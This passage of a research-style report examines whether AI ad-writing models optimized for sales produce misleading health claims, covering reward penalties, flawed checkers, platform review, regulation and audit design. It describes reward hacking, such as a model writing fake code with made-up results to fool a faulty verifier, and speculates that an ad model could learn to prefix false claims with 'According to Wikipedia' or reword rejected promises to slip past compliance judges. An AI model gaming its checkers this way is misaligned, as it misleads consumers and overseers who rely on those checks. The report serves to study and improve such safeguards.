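This process has the main conditions for selection: many versions, payment by sales, and copying of what works. But it does not show that stronger health claims made some videos work, because nobody has reported how Rosabella's videos with bold claims sold compared with its milder ones. Chang credited curiosity and the use of older-looking characters, whom older buyers find credible. A strange story can also attract attention on its own. *The new frontier for ads is racist cartoon AI musical microdrama* (Andrew, 2026) describes an ad for herbal supplements in which a cartoon landscaper sings about a billionaire family's secret of longevity. Chang's script came from an existing video, so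 the AI did not originate its claim.

Platforms' ad reviews also affect how health ads are worded. Reset Tech found that Meta had become better at removing ads that name diseases, and that advertisers responded by varying their ads, apparently to learn which ones would pass. The ads that pass are harder for reviewers to recognise, but not necessarily more truthful. The ads that remain could therefore become vaguer even if bold claims sell better.

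### Following one ad's variants in a public library

Public ad libraries could help separate these explanations. EU law requires large platforms to keep a searchable record of their ads, and Meta's includes the number of people in the EU who saw each ad. A researcher could follow several versions of the same ad and test whether those with stronger claims run longer or reach more people.

A researcher would need to choose ads without regard to their claims, for example by taking a random sample of all ads that mention magnesium. The researcher would then group ads that have the same seller, product, picture, audience and starting week but different wording. Raters who do not know how each ad performed would score the strength of its claim. "Contains 200 mg of magnesium" might score 0, "supports restful sleep" 1 and "ends insomnia in seven nights" 2. Medical reviewers would separately decide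 which claims have adequate evidence, because a strong claim can be true.

A standard statistical model for this kind of data describes the rate at which sellers stop running an ad on day *t* as

*h*(*t*) × exp(*b* × *s*),

where *s* is the claim's score and *h*(*t*) is the rate for an ad in the same group with a score of 0. Each group has its own *h*(*t*), so the model compares an ad only with other versions of itself. If *b* is −0.2, each extra point reduces the rate at which sellers drop the ad by about 18%.

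If intent were the whole explanation, a seller's claims would be strong from the first day and *b* would be close to 0. If cheap production were the explanation, the number of versions would rise when the seller began using AI, and *b* would again be near 0. If ads were selected by results, *b* would be negative and each new batch would resemble the ads kept from the previous one. The explanations can overlap, so a single seller might show all three patterns.

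A negative *b* would not be conclusive, however, because a seller who believes that bold claims work may give them a bigger budget before any results arrive. The library shows neither budgets nor sales, so the researcher would have to look for changes that follow the first few days of results. Meta's delivery system also complicates the comparison of reach, because it can show two versions to different kinds of people. A cooperating platform or seller could avoid these problems by assigning versions at random and sharing the sales figures.

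Removals also make an ad's reach hard to interpret. In Reset Tech's collection, ads that question metformin reached about 700 people each, compared with about 1,900 for all ads that mention diabetes. The more extreme message may have attracted fewer people, but Meta has deleted most of the metformin ads, and some may have disappeared before they could reach many. A study would have to separate ads that the seller stopped from ads that Meta removed, but Meta's notices often don't show which happened. By March 2026, about 237,000 of the ads in the collection were gone, and for two-thirds of those the library showed only a notice that the ad was no longer available.

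The researcher would also have to save the ads every day. Of the ads in the collection that sellers launched after March 2025, 45% had disappeared from the library within a year. Sellers who spread their ads over many disposable pages are also hard to follow. Reset Tech's 350,549 ads came from 22,320 pages, an average of 16 per page, so the researcher would need to group ads by product and wording instead of by page.

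Bouchaud and colleagues have carried out part of this design. They have collected more than 450 million ads since August 2023, grouped those with nearly identical text, and reported how many ads used each wording and how often Meta delivered them. They did not score how strong the claims were or measure how long the ads ran.

Their totals do allow two rough comparisons. One set of weight-loss ads, aimed at France, Germany and Spain, claimed that a celebrity had destroyed the weight-loss industry with a product that melts fat in weeks. Another set, in French, German, Spanish and Italian, opened with ordinary advice about the health benefits of losing weight. Meta delivered the ads in each set an average of about 12,200 times. Among German ads for sexual health products, a version that promised a larger penis and more than two hours of sex averaged about 13,100 deliveries, while a version that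 only asked men whether they were sure of their potency averaged about 9,000.

The stronger claim therefore had no advantage in one comparison and a nearly 50% advantage in the other. Neither figure is an estimate of *w*, because the ads may have promoted different products on different budgets. But researchers could use the same archive to compare ad versions from a single seller, including ads that Meta has since removed from its own library.

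## Constraints on claims during training and writing

Investigators searching ad libraries see a false claim only after it has run. The company that owns the ad-writing model can act earlier, by changing the reward for false claims during training or by limiting what the model can write after training.

### Penalties and hard constraints

A hard constraint excludes any text that fails a truth check, however well it would sell, and training optimizes for conversions among the rest. A penalty only subtracts from the reward, so a text that fails the check can still earn a higher reward than one that passes if it sells well enough.

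Suppose a false claim adds 0.4 to the reward of a magnesium ad, and the company subtracts 1 whenever its checker detects the claim. If the checker catches 30% of false claims, the penalty averages 0.3, so the claim still raises the reward by 0.1 on average. If it catches 80%, the claim lowers the reward by 0.4. The break-even point is 40%. But a claim that added 2 would raise the reward by 1 even if the checker caught it every time. A hard constraint would block that claim whenever the checker caught it.

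The size of the penalty therefore matters, and developers often set it by hand. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the developer set a limit on violations, such as 1% of outputs. The penalty grows while violations exceed the limit and shrinks once they fall below it. In a simple grid game, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, this method kept models closer to their limits without making them worse at the task.

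Girgis and colleagues also identify a problem in how developers combine rewards. In GRPO, a common training method, the model writes several drafts for each prompt. Each draft's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the spread of rewards in the group. If developers add the sales reward and the penalty together before scoring, a wide spread in predicted sales shrinks the effect of the penalty. Scoring each part separately before combining them avoids this.

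### Training against an imperfect checker

The example above assumes that the checker misses false claims at random, but most checkers miss the same kinds of claim every time. A checker might always catch "ends insomnia" but never catch a phrase that only implies better sleep, such as "the nights you remember from your twenties".

Suppose 5% of a model's ads are misleading, and the checker catches 80% of these. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, the formula for training predicts two very different results at the optimum:

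- If the misses are random, every misleading ad loses 0.4 on average, and the misleading share falls from 5% to about 0.1%.
- If the checker always catches four-fifths of the misleading ads and always misses the rest, the missed ones keep their full advantage of 0.4. The misleading share rises to about 36%, and the checker flags fewer than one ad in 10,000.

In the second case, flagged violations would almost disappear while misleading ads became seven times as common. An adjustable penalty would not help, because the flagged share would be far below any reasonable limit, so the penalty would shrink.

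Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the effect of such blind spots by training models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty checkers. Random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", a model learned to write imitation computer code with made-up results, and its accuracy collapsed to almost zero. The checker's initial overall error rate did not predict the outcome, and accuracy could collapse even when that rate was very low.

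In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) similarly conclude from 58 studies that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find an error and exploit it repeatedly. Their closest case to health advertising is an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, who trained a model on medical questions and had another model judge its answers against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, there was no such trend. Even with the stronger judge, judges working without the list preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, so the list had left out things that mattered.

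Checking some outputs more carefully helps, but it may take a lot of checking. Gupta and Joshi report that in the arithmetic experiments, a perfect checker had to replace the faulty one on every second training step to prevent collapse. For health claims, the closest equivalent to a perfect checker is an expert who reads the trials.

### How RELATE combines sales and quality

Baidu's *RELATE* (February 2026) first defines the task as maximizing the click-through conversion rate (CTCVR) among texts that meet minimum standards of quality and variety. Because that is difficult to solve directly at scale, Baidu's researchers "softened" these hard constraints into penalties within a single reward that also includes predicted CTCVR.

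The quality part covers length, format, relevance, factual correctness and "risk control", which discourages exaggerated or misleading claims. Risk control relies on patterns in past violations, a judgment of the text's meaning and a blacklist of risky words. The system penalizes a blacklisted word directly, so the model can learn which word caused the problem. It adds this penalty after calculating the scores for the group of drafts, so a wide spread in predicted sales does not shrink the penalty, although it can shrink the scores for correctness and relevance.

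The researchers built RELATE by training the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on 400,000 search ads, then compared it with two earlier Baidu systems on live traffic. The share of ad views that led to a click and then a conversion (CTCVR) was 9.19% higher with RELATE than with the older system, and about 3.7% higher than with a version of Qwen3-8B that had learned from selected ads and had its output filtered afterwards. Baidu's automated compliance screening passed 73.0% of the older system's texts, 82.7% of the filtered system's and 94.0% of RELATE's. Sales and compliance can therefore rise together, at least when compliance means passing the company's own screening.

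The most revealing results come from versions of the model trained with only some of the rewards. The table shows each version after 150 training steps. Semantic quality combines correctness, relevance and risk control.

| Rewards used in training | Predicted CTCVR | Semantic quality |
|---|---|---|
| Length and format only | 0.128% | 0.881 |
| Predicted CTCVR added | 0.450% | 0.658 |
| Variety added | 0.320% | 0.621 |
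| Semantic quality added | 0.184% | 0.935 |
| Full RELATE, with word-level penalties | 0.203% | 0.939 |

The first two rows compare the same model trained with and without a reward for sales, which is close to the test missing from the study of INTERACTOR, Baidu's later system. Adding the reward lowered semantic quality by a quarter. This is some of the best evidence that optimizing real ad copy for conversions makes it worse unless something in the reward prevents it. But the researchers report only one set of results for each version, and they do not report the three parts of semantic quality separately, so the drop could come more from irrelevant text than from exaggerated claims.

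The table also shows that adding the semantic quality reward cut predicted CTCVR by 43%, and that the word-level penalties recovered a little of that. The loss in real sales may be much smaller, because a model trained only to raise a prediction can score well by exploiting the predictor's mistakes. The researchers did not test the partial versions on live traffic. In other studies, INTERACTOR lost few predicted clicks by removing unsupported claims, while penalizing misaligned strategies made the courtroom models less persuasive.

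### RELATE's health ads

All three published examples answer health searches, about weight loss, short-sightedness in children and hair loss. In some ways RELATE's texts are more careful than the older ones. The older weight-loss text says that fat cells renew themselves every 90 days, although they last for years. RELATE's text recommends losing 0.5 to 1 kg a week with a high-protein diet. For short-sightedness, the older text offers an unnamed 15-minute daily method to try at home, while RELATE's text mentions lenses fitted to each child.

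The new texts also contain claims of their own. The weight-loss title describes the programme as "Science-Backed", and the hair-loss title includes the phrase "Science-Based Treatment Brings Hope". According to the text on short-sightedness, the condition need not mean a lifetime of glasses if parents act within a critical window. An advertiser would need evidence for each of these claims. The description of RELATE's reward does not mention looking up trials of the advertised product, so "science-backed" can pass even if no supporting science exists.

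### Lists of approved claims

A company can have people judge the evidence beforehand instead of asking a model to do it. Procter & Gamble's Claim Advisor stores legally approved claims, each with a number linking it to the technical documents that support it. A user describes what they want to say, and the tool finds the approved claims closest in meaning. According to Liang and colleagues, staff can reuse these directly for a similar version of the product or for the same product in another sales channel. Any claim the language model drafts must still go through technical tests and legal review.

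Of the methods in this section, this one comes closest to judging scientific support, because a person has compared each claim with the documents behind it. But Liang and colleagues measured only how appealing the new claims were to consumers, and did not report how many failed the later review. Reuse is also risky because products with similar descriptions can have different doses, and the FTC expects the evidence to match the dose on sale.

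To apply the method to the magnesium capsule, the seller could approve three statements for use in the EU:

- Contains 200 mg of magnesium.
- Magnesium contributes to a reduction of tiredness and fatigue.
- Magnesium contributes to normal psychological function.

The model would choose from the list, and software would insert the exact wording. This is a hard constraint, because a claim that isn't on the list, such as "Ends insomnia in seven nights", could never appear, even if it would have sold ten times as many capsules.

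The model still has to write text around the approved statements. It might produce "Awake at 3 a.m. again? DeepNight contains 200 mg of magnesium, which contributes to a reduction of tiredness and fatigue." Both statements of fact are on the list, but many readers would take the ad to mean that the capsules treat insomnia. The product name and the opening question, which are not on the list, create that impression. Showing the ad to people who search for "insomnia cure" would strengthen the impression.

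Choosing ads by clicks could make this worse. If the company tests fifty opening lines with the same approved statements, the one that gets the most clicks may well be the one that implies the biggest benefit. The seller could prevent this by approving whole ads, including names, pictures and search keywords, but the model would then have little to write. None of the studies here measures how many sales a seller loses by using only approved claims.

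### Text tied to product facts

A looser approach gives the model a file of facts and lets it choose its own words. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes AI Realtor, a system that writes property listings this way. One part of the system keeps the text to the facts about the property, and another adapts it to the buyer's preferences. In a test with human participants, its listings beat those of human experts 70% of the time while being about as accurate. The test did not include an unrestricted version of the system, so it does not show whether the restriction made the listings less effective.

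A surveyor could record most facts about a house, such as the number of bedrooms. A file of facts about a supplement would list the dose and ingredients, which are just as easy to check but don't show whether the capsules work. To support a claim about sleep, the file would also need the results of all the relevant trials, including those that found no benefit.

### Models that apply advertising rules

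A company can check the finished text against the advertising rules instead of limiting what the model writes from. In *Structuring Reasoning for Complex Rules Beyond Flat Representations*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to make language models better at such checks. (They are not the team that simulated markets of competing brands.) Their method selects a reasoning template suited to the ad. The model makes an initial assessment, extracts the relevant words and matches them to the rules, then reviews that assessment before deciding.

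Yang and colleagues tested it on EVADE, a collection of 2,833 texts and 13,961 images from Chinese online shops, in categories such as weight loss, height growth and health supplements. A model's answer counted as partly correct if it named at least one of the right rule categories. With the templates, Qwen-2.5-7B's score on the texts rose from 34.1% to 62.5%. This was the largest gain of any model, but the researchers had selected the templates by how well they worked with Qwen-2.5-7B.

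Health supplements were the hardest category. Qwen-2.5-7B's score rose from 29.6% to 41.4% in that category, and none of the models tested on text named exactly the right categories for more than 35% of the supplement ads. A model that labels a heart claim as a liver claim has still flagged a violation, so these models would not necessarily miss two-thirds of violations. Newer models may also do better.

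The rules concern wording, so better accuracy would not make this a test of scientific support. Yang and colleagues print the full instructions for health products, which list 24 kinds of violation. An ad may mention kidney stones but may not also say "clear". Calling a product "safe" is a violation however good the safety data are. Insomnia falls under "mild illnesses", so "ends insomnia in seven nights" would be a violation even if a large trial had proved it.

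The instructions also require the model to treat any text that explicitly cites an authoritative source, such as Wikipedia or a book, as unrelated to any violation. This exemption probably exists to protect educational material, but a seller could exploit it. If a company used these rules to penalize violations during training, its ad-writing model could learn to begin every false claim with "According to Wikipedia", much as the arithmetic model learned to write imitation Python.

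### Rewriting rejected ads

Tencent's system repairs ads that have already failed review. It is described in *R³* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) and starts with a rejected video ad and the policy it broke. (This is a different Chen from the one who worked on Alibaba's product titles.) A model replaces the offending sentences, and other software re-records the speech in a copy of the original voice and changes the on-screen text.

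The reward does not depend on clicks or sales, and it works almost like a hard constraint against violations. A rewrite receives a large reward if it passes Tencent's violation detector and almost none if it fails. Small bonuses for changing few sentences and preserving the advertiser's message apply only to rewrites that pass, so they cannot offset a violation.

Chen and colleagues trained the system on about 11,000 rejected ads and tested it on another 1,000. Of the rewrites, 85.5% passed. The rate was 98.9% for superlatives such as "No. 1", but only 76.2% for misleading exaggeration, the type of violation closest to a false health claim. In a three-day live test, advertisers adopted the system's rewrites 21% more often than those of a simpler version. Adoption shows that advertisers were willing to use the new text, but it doesn't measure whether that text sold as well as the rejected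 text.

The bonuses still lowered compliance, because a model trained to change little will sometimes change too little. When Chen and colleagues rewarded only compliance in that stage of training, 89.9% of rewrites passed, but the model changed 11.3 sentences per ad instead of 7.5.

A superlative is easy to delete, but exaggeration is often part of the message, which the system is rewarded for keeping. A language model scores each edit, giving full marks for replacing forbidden terms with acceptable synonyms if the core marketing message survives, and zero if key product information is lost. If the rejected line is "ends insomnia in seven nights", the rewrite "one week to the nights you've been missing" keeps the promise and might pass the detector. The honest alternative, "contains 200 mg of magnesium", drops the promise and could lose the bonus.

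The detector's policies also concern wording, and prohibit a statement that a course has helped 5,000 students pass an exam even if the number is correct. The detector supplied the reward and appears to have supplied the pass rates too, so a false promise in acceptable words would count as a success in both. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their system is tuned to one moderation system and a fixed set of rules, and may need new data and training when those rules change.

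## Ad review, outside audits and law enforcement

A health claim that gets past the advertiser's own checks still has to pass the platform's review. Regulators and competitors can challenge the ad once it is running, but by then the public has seen it.

### The health-claim rules of Meta, Google and TikTok

The main rules are in Meta's *Health and Wellness* policy, Google's *Unreliable claims* page and TikTok's *Misleading and false content* (2025). TikTok's *Weight Management and Body Image* (2025) adds rules for diet products.

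| Platform | Cures | Other promises |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | No claim to cure any of 11 listed diseases, such as diabetes and cancer; claims to treat or manage their symptoms are allowed | No exaggerated or extreme claims, and no specific result by a set time without a disclaimer or qualifier |
| Google | No unproven cures for incurable ailments and no "cure-all" products | No improbable result presented as likely; a guarantee requires a clear refund policy |
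| TikTok | No cures for incurable diseases | No promised or exaggerated results; no claim that a product causes weight loss without diet or exercise |

"Ends insomnia in seven nights" would probably break all three sets of rules, but Meta might allow it with a disclaimer such as "results may vary", because insomnia is not one of the 11 diseases. "Supports restful sleep" would probably pass on all three platforms, whatever the trials of magnesium show. None of these policies requires a supplement seller to submit clinical trials before the ad runs.

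An ad can follow a platform's rules and still break the law. Google lets a testimonial claim specific results if the ad includes a visible disclaimer that results vary, but such a disclaimer may not satisfy the FTC. Platforms' rules can also prohibit ads whose claims are true. TikTok prohibits ads for fat-burning pills in dozens of countries, including the US and the UK, whether or not a particular pill works.

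Some of TikTok's national rules require evidence. For Australia, TikTok's *Healthcare and Pharmaceuticals* (2025) allows only substantiated information in ads for therapeutic goods and requires advertisers to prove that anyone giving a testimonial has used the product. Its list of rules for the United States has no entry for dietary supplements.

The rules also change, so a study could count fewer policy violations after a change even if the ads stayed the same. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' policies, reports that Meta merged its weight-loss rules into a broader health category and removed explicit prohibitions on certain body-image claims. The earlier version, as quoted by the attorneys general in *Weight Loss Advertisements*, barred side-by-side comparisons for weight-loss products. The current one allows ads to show a product's effect and how long noticeable results took.

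### Review before an ad runs

Meta starts reviewing ads before they run, mainly with automated tools, and usually finishes within 24 hours, according to its *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*. The review can cover an ad's text, pictures, targeting and landing page. Meta warns that the review may miss violations, and the company can check ads again later. If an ad fails, the advertiser can appeal, or edit the ad and submit it as a new one.

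A seller with an ad-writing model can produce new wordings almost for free. If each wording of a misleading claim independently has a 90% chance of rejection, a seller who submits twenty has an 88% chance of getting at least one through. The real chance would be lower if the review system detected the claim in any wording, or if Meta restricted the account after several rejections.

Google gives at least seven days' warning before it suspends an account for unreliable claims. According to PPC Land's *Google's 2025 Ads Safety Report*, by the end of 2025 Google was instantly reviewing most new responsive search ads, which it assembles from headlines and descriptions that the advertiser supplies. Instant review stops bad ads sooner, but it also lets sellers learn more quickly which wordings pass.

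Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* gives the most detailed figures. Google blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads in 2025, including 87.8 million under its healthcare and medicines policies, and restricted another 119.3 million health ads. These figures do not show how many misleading health claims Google caught, because its rule on unreliable claims falls under misrepresentation, a separate category that accounted for 421.5 million blocked or removed ads across all subjects.

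The report also states that Google blocked over 99% of policy-violating ads before anyone saw them. Elsewhere it describes the same figure as a share of the ads Google blocked or removed, which leaves out violations Google never found. Measuring the true share would require people to check a random sample of approved ads.

Wrongful account suspensions are just as hard to judge. Google reports 80% fewer of them than the year before but does not say how many there were. Its total suspensions also fell, from 39.2 million in 2024 to 24.9 million in 2025.

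### Repeat offenders

The best information on repeat offenders comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters described in November 2025, in an article reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems put the probability of fraud at 95% or higher. If those estimates were accurate, nine out of ten advertisers rated at 90% were fraudulent, and Meta would have let all ten keep advertising.

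Meta charged advertisers more to win an ad auction if it suspected them of fraud but they fell below the threshold. This works like a penalty in a training reward, because an ad that sells well enough can still run. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that scam reports fell and ad revenue dropped slightly when the company tested the change.

Meta did not block a small advertiser until it had at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some of the biggest spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. In early 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take any action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. Stone said that this figure was not a hard limit and that the documents gave a selective view of the company's work. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

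These documents are mostly about fraud, so they don't give an error rate for health claims. One finding probably applies to health ads too. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, the company's staff concluded that only 23% broke its rules. According to a Meta presentation, the rest "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter".

Removing an ad may not stop the seller. *TikTok removes AI weight loss ads from fake Boots account* describes an account that imitated the British pharmacy chain Boots and used AI-generated health professionals to sell weight-loss drugs. After TikTok took the videos down, the account uploaded the same ones again.

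### What ad libraries reveal

Meta's public Ad Library shows all ads currently running. For ads about politics and social issues, it also shows a spending range and keeps the record for seven years.

EU law requires more information about commercial ads. Under Article 39 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, the largest platforms must keep each ad in a public repository until a year after it last ran. Each entry must include the ad's content, the advertiser, who paid for it, the dates it ran, the main targeting criteria and the number of people reached.

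The law does not require platforms to disclose clicks, sales or spending, or to report results separately for each version of an ad's text. An advertiser using Meta's Text Generation tool can run up to five texts at once, and a single total for the ad would not reveal which text Meta's delivery system showed most often. For example, researchers could see that a magnesium ad reached 80,000 people, but not how many of them saw a version promising to end insomnia.

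If a platform removes an ad because it is illegal or breaks the platform's rules, the repository must leave out the ad's content and the advertiser's name. This protects the public from the claim, but the most blatant claims are then the most likely to disappear from the evidence. A researcher who compares old ads with new ones could mistake stricter enforcement for more honest writing.

### Automated monitoring in the UK

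The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which the UK advertising industry funds, now uses software to collect ads from social media, search engines and websites, rather than relying mainly on complaints. AI models flag ads that may break the rules, and staff then decide what to do (ASA, *Active Ad Monitoring system*). The system processed 59.6 million ads in 2025, up from 28 million in 2024.

Advertisers amended or removed 22,383 ads in 2025 as a result of the ASA's work, according to the *ASA & CAP Annual Report 2025*. The ASA's *2025 objectives and KPIs* shows that all but 399 of these ads were for prescription-only medicines. UK law prohibits advertising such medicines to the public, so a reviewer only has to establish that the ad promotes one. In a July 2025 ruling, the ad's image of part of an injection pen, the words "once-a-week" and a 10% discount were enough to show this. Judging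 whether a supplement improves sleep takes much longer, and the ASA's total includes few such cases.

More About Advertising's *Weight loss drugs are popping up faster than the ASA can handle* (2026) reports that the ASA banned six more ads in October 2026, some from repeat offenders. Other companies have responded to such bans by offering "medicated weight loss programmes" instead of naming an injection.

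A trial on alcohol ads is a better model for measuring health claims. The ASA collected every alcohol ad its system could capture in early 2025, nearly 6,000 in total, and used language models to check them against all the alcohol rules. About 96% appeared to comply. This figure estimates the overall compliance rate because the ASA did not select ads that looked suspicious. Staff reviewed the flagged ads, which catches false alarms but not missed violations, so the real rate could be lower.

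### Recent cases in the United States

US regulators have recently focused on compounded (pharmacy-mixed) weight-loss drugs. The FDA sent more than 40 warning letters about them in late 2025 and 25 more in June 2026, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA takes aim at misleading claims for compounded GLP-1 drugs* (2026). The FDA announced another 30 in March 2026. Across all drug advertising, the agency sent thousands of letters in six months, more than in the preceding decade, according to Xavier's *FDA Warns 30 Telehealth Companies Against Illegal Marketing Of Compounded GLP-1s*.

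Some of the claims the FDA objected to in June sound modest. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026) mentions "clinically studied ingredients" and drugs from an "FDA-approved pharmacy". Researchers have studied the active ingredients, but in the approved drugs, and the FDA does not approve pharmacies. An automated check that looks for promised cures would probably miss both phrases.

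The FTC's main recent weight-loss case was against the telemedicine company NextMed. Inside Privacy's *FTC Targets Weight Loss Membership Program* reports that, according to the complaint, NextMed claimed its members lost an average of 53 pounds and 23% of their body weight. The FTC also alleged that the company used fake testimonials and distorted its customer reviews. NextMed and its principals agreed to pay $150,000.

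Kelley Drye's *The FTC Takes a ShOt at Telehealth Program for Allegedly Deceptive Pricing* describes the FTC's case against a telehealth program as the first under chair Andrew Ferguson to include a count on health or weight-loss claims. The order also returned to a more flexible requirement for evidence. An audit that applied the stricter 2022 guidance could therefore classify some ads as misleading that the FTC would not now challenge.

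The National Advertising Division (NAD) is an industry body that reviews national advertising and can refer companies that ignore it to the FTC. In August 2026, one of its vice-presidents pointed out that an avatar endorsing a product cannot have used it or felt its benefits, according to MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026). If an AI-generated woman says that magnesium cured her insomnia, her testimonial is false even if magnesium works. TikTok requires advertisers to label AI-generated people, but a label does not make the testimonial true. Since October 2024, an FTC rule has prohibited testimonials from people who do not exist, with civil penalties for companies that knowingly use them.

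### Liability when a platform's tool writes the claim

Suppose the magnesium seller types "contains 200 mg of magnesium", the platform's tool suggests "ends insomnia in seven nights", and the seller approves the suggestion. Under US law, the seller is responsible for the claim, whoever or whatever wrote it. Meta's terms make advertisers responsible for complying with the law, and TikTok requires advertisers of therapeutic goods in Australia to guarantee that their material complies.

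The platform's liability is less certain. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act generally protects online services from liability for information that somebody else provides, but not for information they are responsible, even in part, for creating or developing. A platform could argue that its tool only rephrases what the advertiser typed and that the advertiser makes the final choice. That argument is weaker if the tool itself added the promise to end insomnia, and weaker still if it published the text without the advertiser's approval.

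The Australian businessman Andrew Forrest sued Meta over scam ads that used his likeness. In June 2024, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the lawsuit, partly because it was unclear whether Meta's advertising tools were neutral or had contributed to the ads' content. The ruling did not find Meta liable, and it did not concern a health claim.

Under EU law, a platform that stores other people's content is generally not liable for it unless it knows the content is illegal. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that a marketplace could lose this protection if it took an active role, for example by helping sellers optimize the presentation of their offers. Writing the ad for the seller looks like an active role, but the case did not involve AI-generated text.

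Liability for misleading ads affects who has a reason to keep false claims out of the training. If only advertisers are liable, the platform collects the extra revenue from a persuasive false claim and bears little of the cost.

### A before-and-after audit

Reviews and court cases deal with ads one at a time, so they cannot show whether optimization made misleading claims more common. An audit that could show this would work as follows:

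1. The platform saves its ad-writing model before tuning it on clicks or sales, and again afterwards.
2. Both versions write ads for the same randomly chosen health products, from the same briefs and with the same settings. The auditor keeps every draft, including those that the platform's review would reject.
3. Medical reviewers who have not seen the ads summarize the trials of each product.
4. Experts read the ads in random order without knowing which version wrote them. They decide what each ad implies, then compare it with the evidence.
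5. The auditor calculates the misleading share twice, first counting every draft equally and then weighting each ad by its showings.
6. The auditor repeats the process after each round of tuning, using the original model as a fixed baseline.

Training a third version of the model for just as long on randomly chosen ads would show whether any change came from optimizing for clicks or only from the extra training.

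The number of ads required depends on the size of the change. With an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the number for each version is roughly

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the misleading shares before and after tuning. The first two rows of the table use rates from El and Zou's simulated market, and the others are invented.

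| Share before | Share after | Ads needed from each version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91% | 1.43% | about 6,700 |
| 2.28% | 2.60% | about 36,500 |
| 5% | 6% | about 8,200 |
| 10% | 15% | about 680 |
| 20% | 30% | about 290 |

Health ads could be easier to study than El and Zou's electronics ads because misleading claims are probably more common in them. But ads for the same product tend to share claims, so ten ads for one supplement provide less information than one ad for each of ten supplements. The formula treats every ad as independent, so it would underestimate the number of ads needed. Using the same products for both versions makes up for some of the lost information.

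Weighting by showings reduces precision further. The effective number of ads is

(Σ*n*)² / Σ*n*²,

where *n* is the number of showings for each ad. If ten ads out of 1,000 share 90% of the showings equally, the weighted result is about as precise as an unweighted result from 12 ads. The experts could judge all ten and so establish most of what the public saw. But they would have little basis for predicting what the same tuning would do in another campaign.

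### Testing the automated judges

If two experts each spend ten minutes reviewing every ad, the comparison in the first row takes about 4,500 hours and the one in the second row takes more than 24,000. An auditor will therefore want a language model to do most of the judging.

An audit will understate a real increase in misleading ads if its judge misses the same fraction of them before and after tuning. If the judge misses a larger fraction after tuning, the audit may show a decrease. Suppose tuning doubles the misleading share from 10% to 20% but replaces direct promises with hints. If the judge catches 90% of the misleading ads before tuning and 40% afterwards, the audit would show a fall from 9% to 8%.

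The experts therefore have to check the judge on health ads from both versions of the model. Good results on shipping offers or alcohol rules are not enough, since the models Yang and colleagues tested on Chinese advertising rules had the most trouble with supplements. The auditor also shouldn't use a judge that supplied the training reward, because the tuned model may have learned which claims that judge misses.

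This check takes a lot of work. The experts need about 250 misleading ads to estimate a catch rate of around 80% to within 5 percentage points. If 5% of the ads are misleading, they would have to read about 5,000 randomly chosen ads to find that many, and they need a separate set for each version. They could find misleading ads faster by concentrating on the ones the judge flagged, but they would also need to read a random sample of the rest to learn what it missed.

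### Access to the platform's data

An outsider cannot carry out this audit with a public ad library, which contains only ads that the seller chose and the platform approved. It leaves out discarded drafts and what the model wrote before tuning. The auditor needs the model from before and after tuning, the drafts, the advertisers' edits, the review decisions and how often each text was shown. Records of randomized tests would also help, because without them the auditor can't tell whether an ad did well because of its wording or because of the audience the delivery system chose.

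Some of this data might be available under the Digital Services Act. Article 40 lets approved researchers request non-public data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks in the EU, including risks to public health. A platform can object if disclosure would endanger trade secrets, and an unreleased ad-writing model would probably qualify as one. Article 37 requires these platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance with the Act, but the audit does not have to compare an ad-writing model's claims before and after tuning.

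None of the published accounts of AdLlama or of the systems at Alibaba, Amazon, JD.com and Baidu includes an audit of this kind. Baidu's researchers came closest by testing partial versions of RELATE, but they did not report misleading claims separately from other faults in the text.
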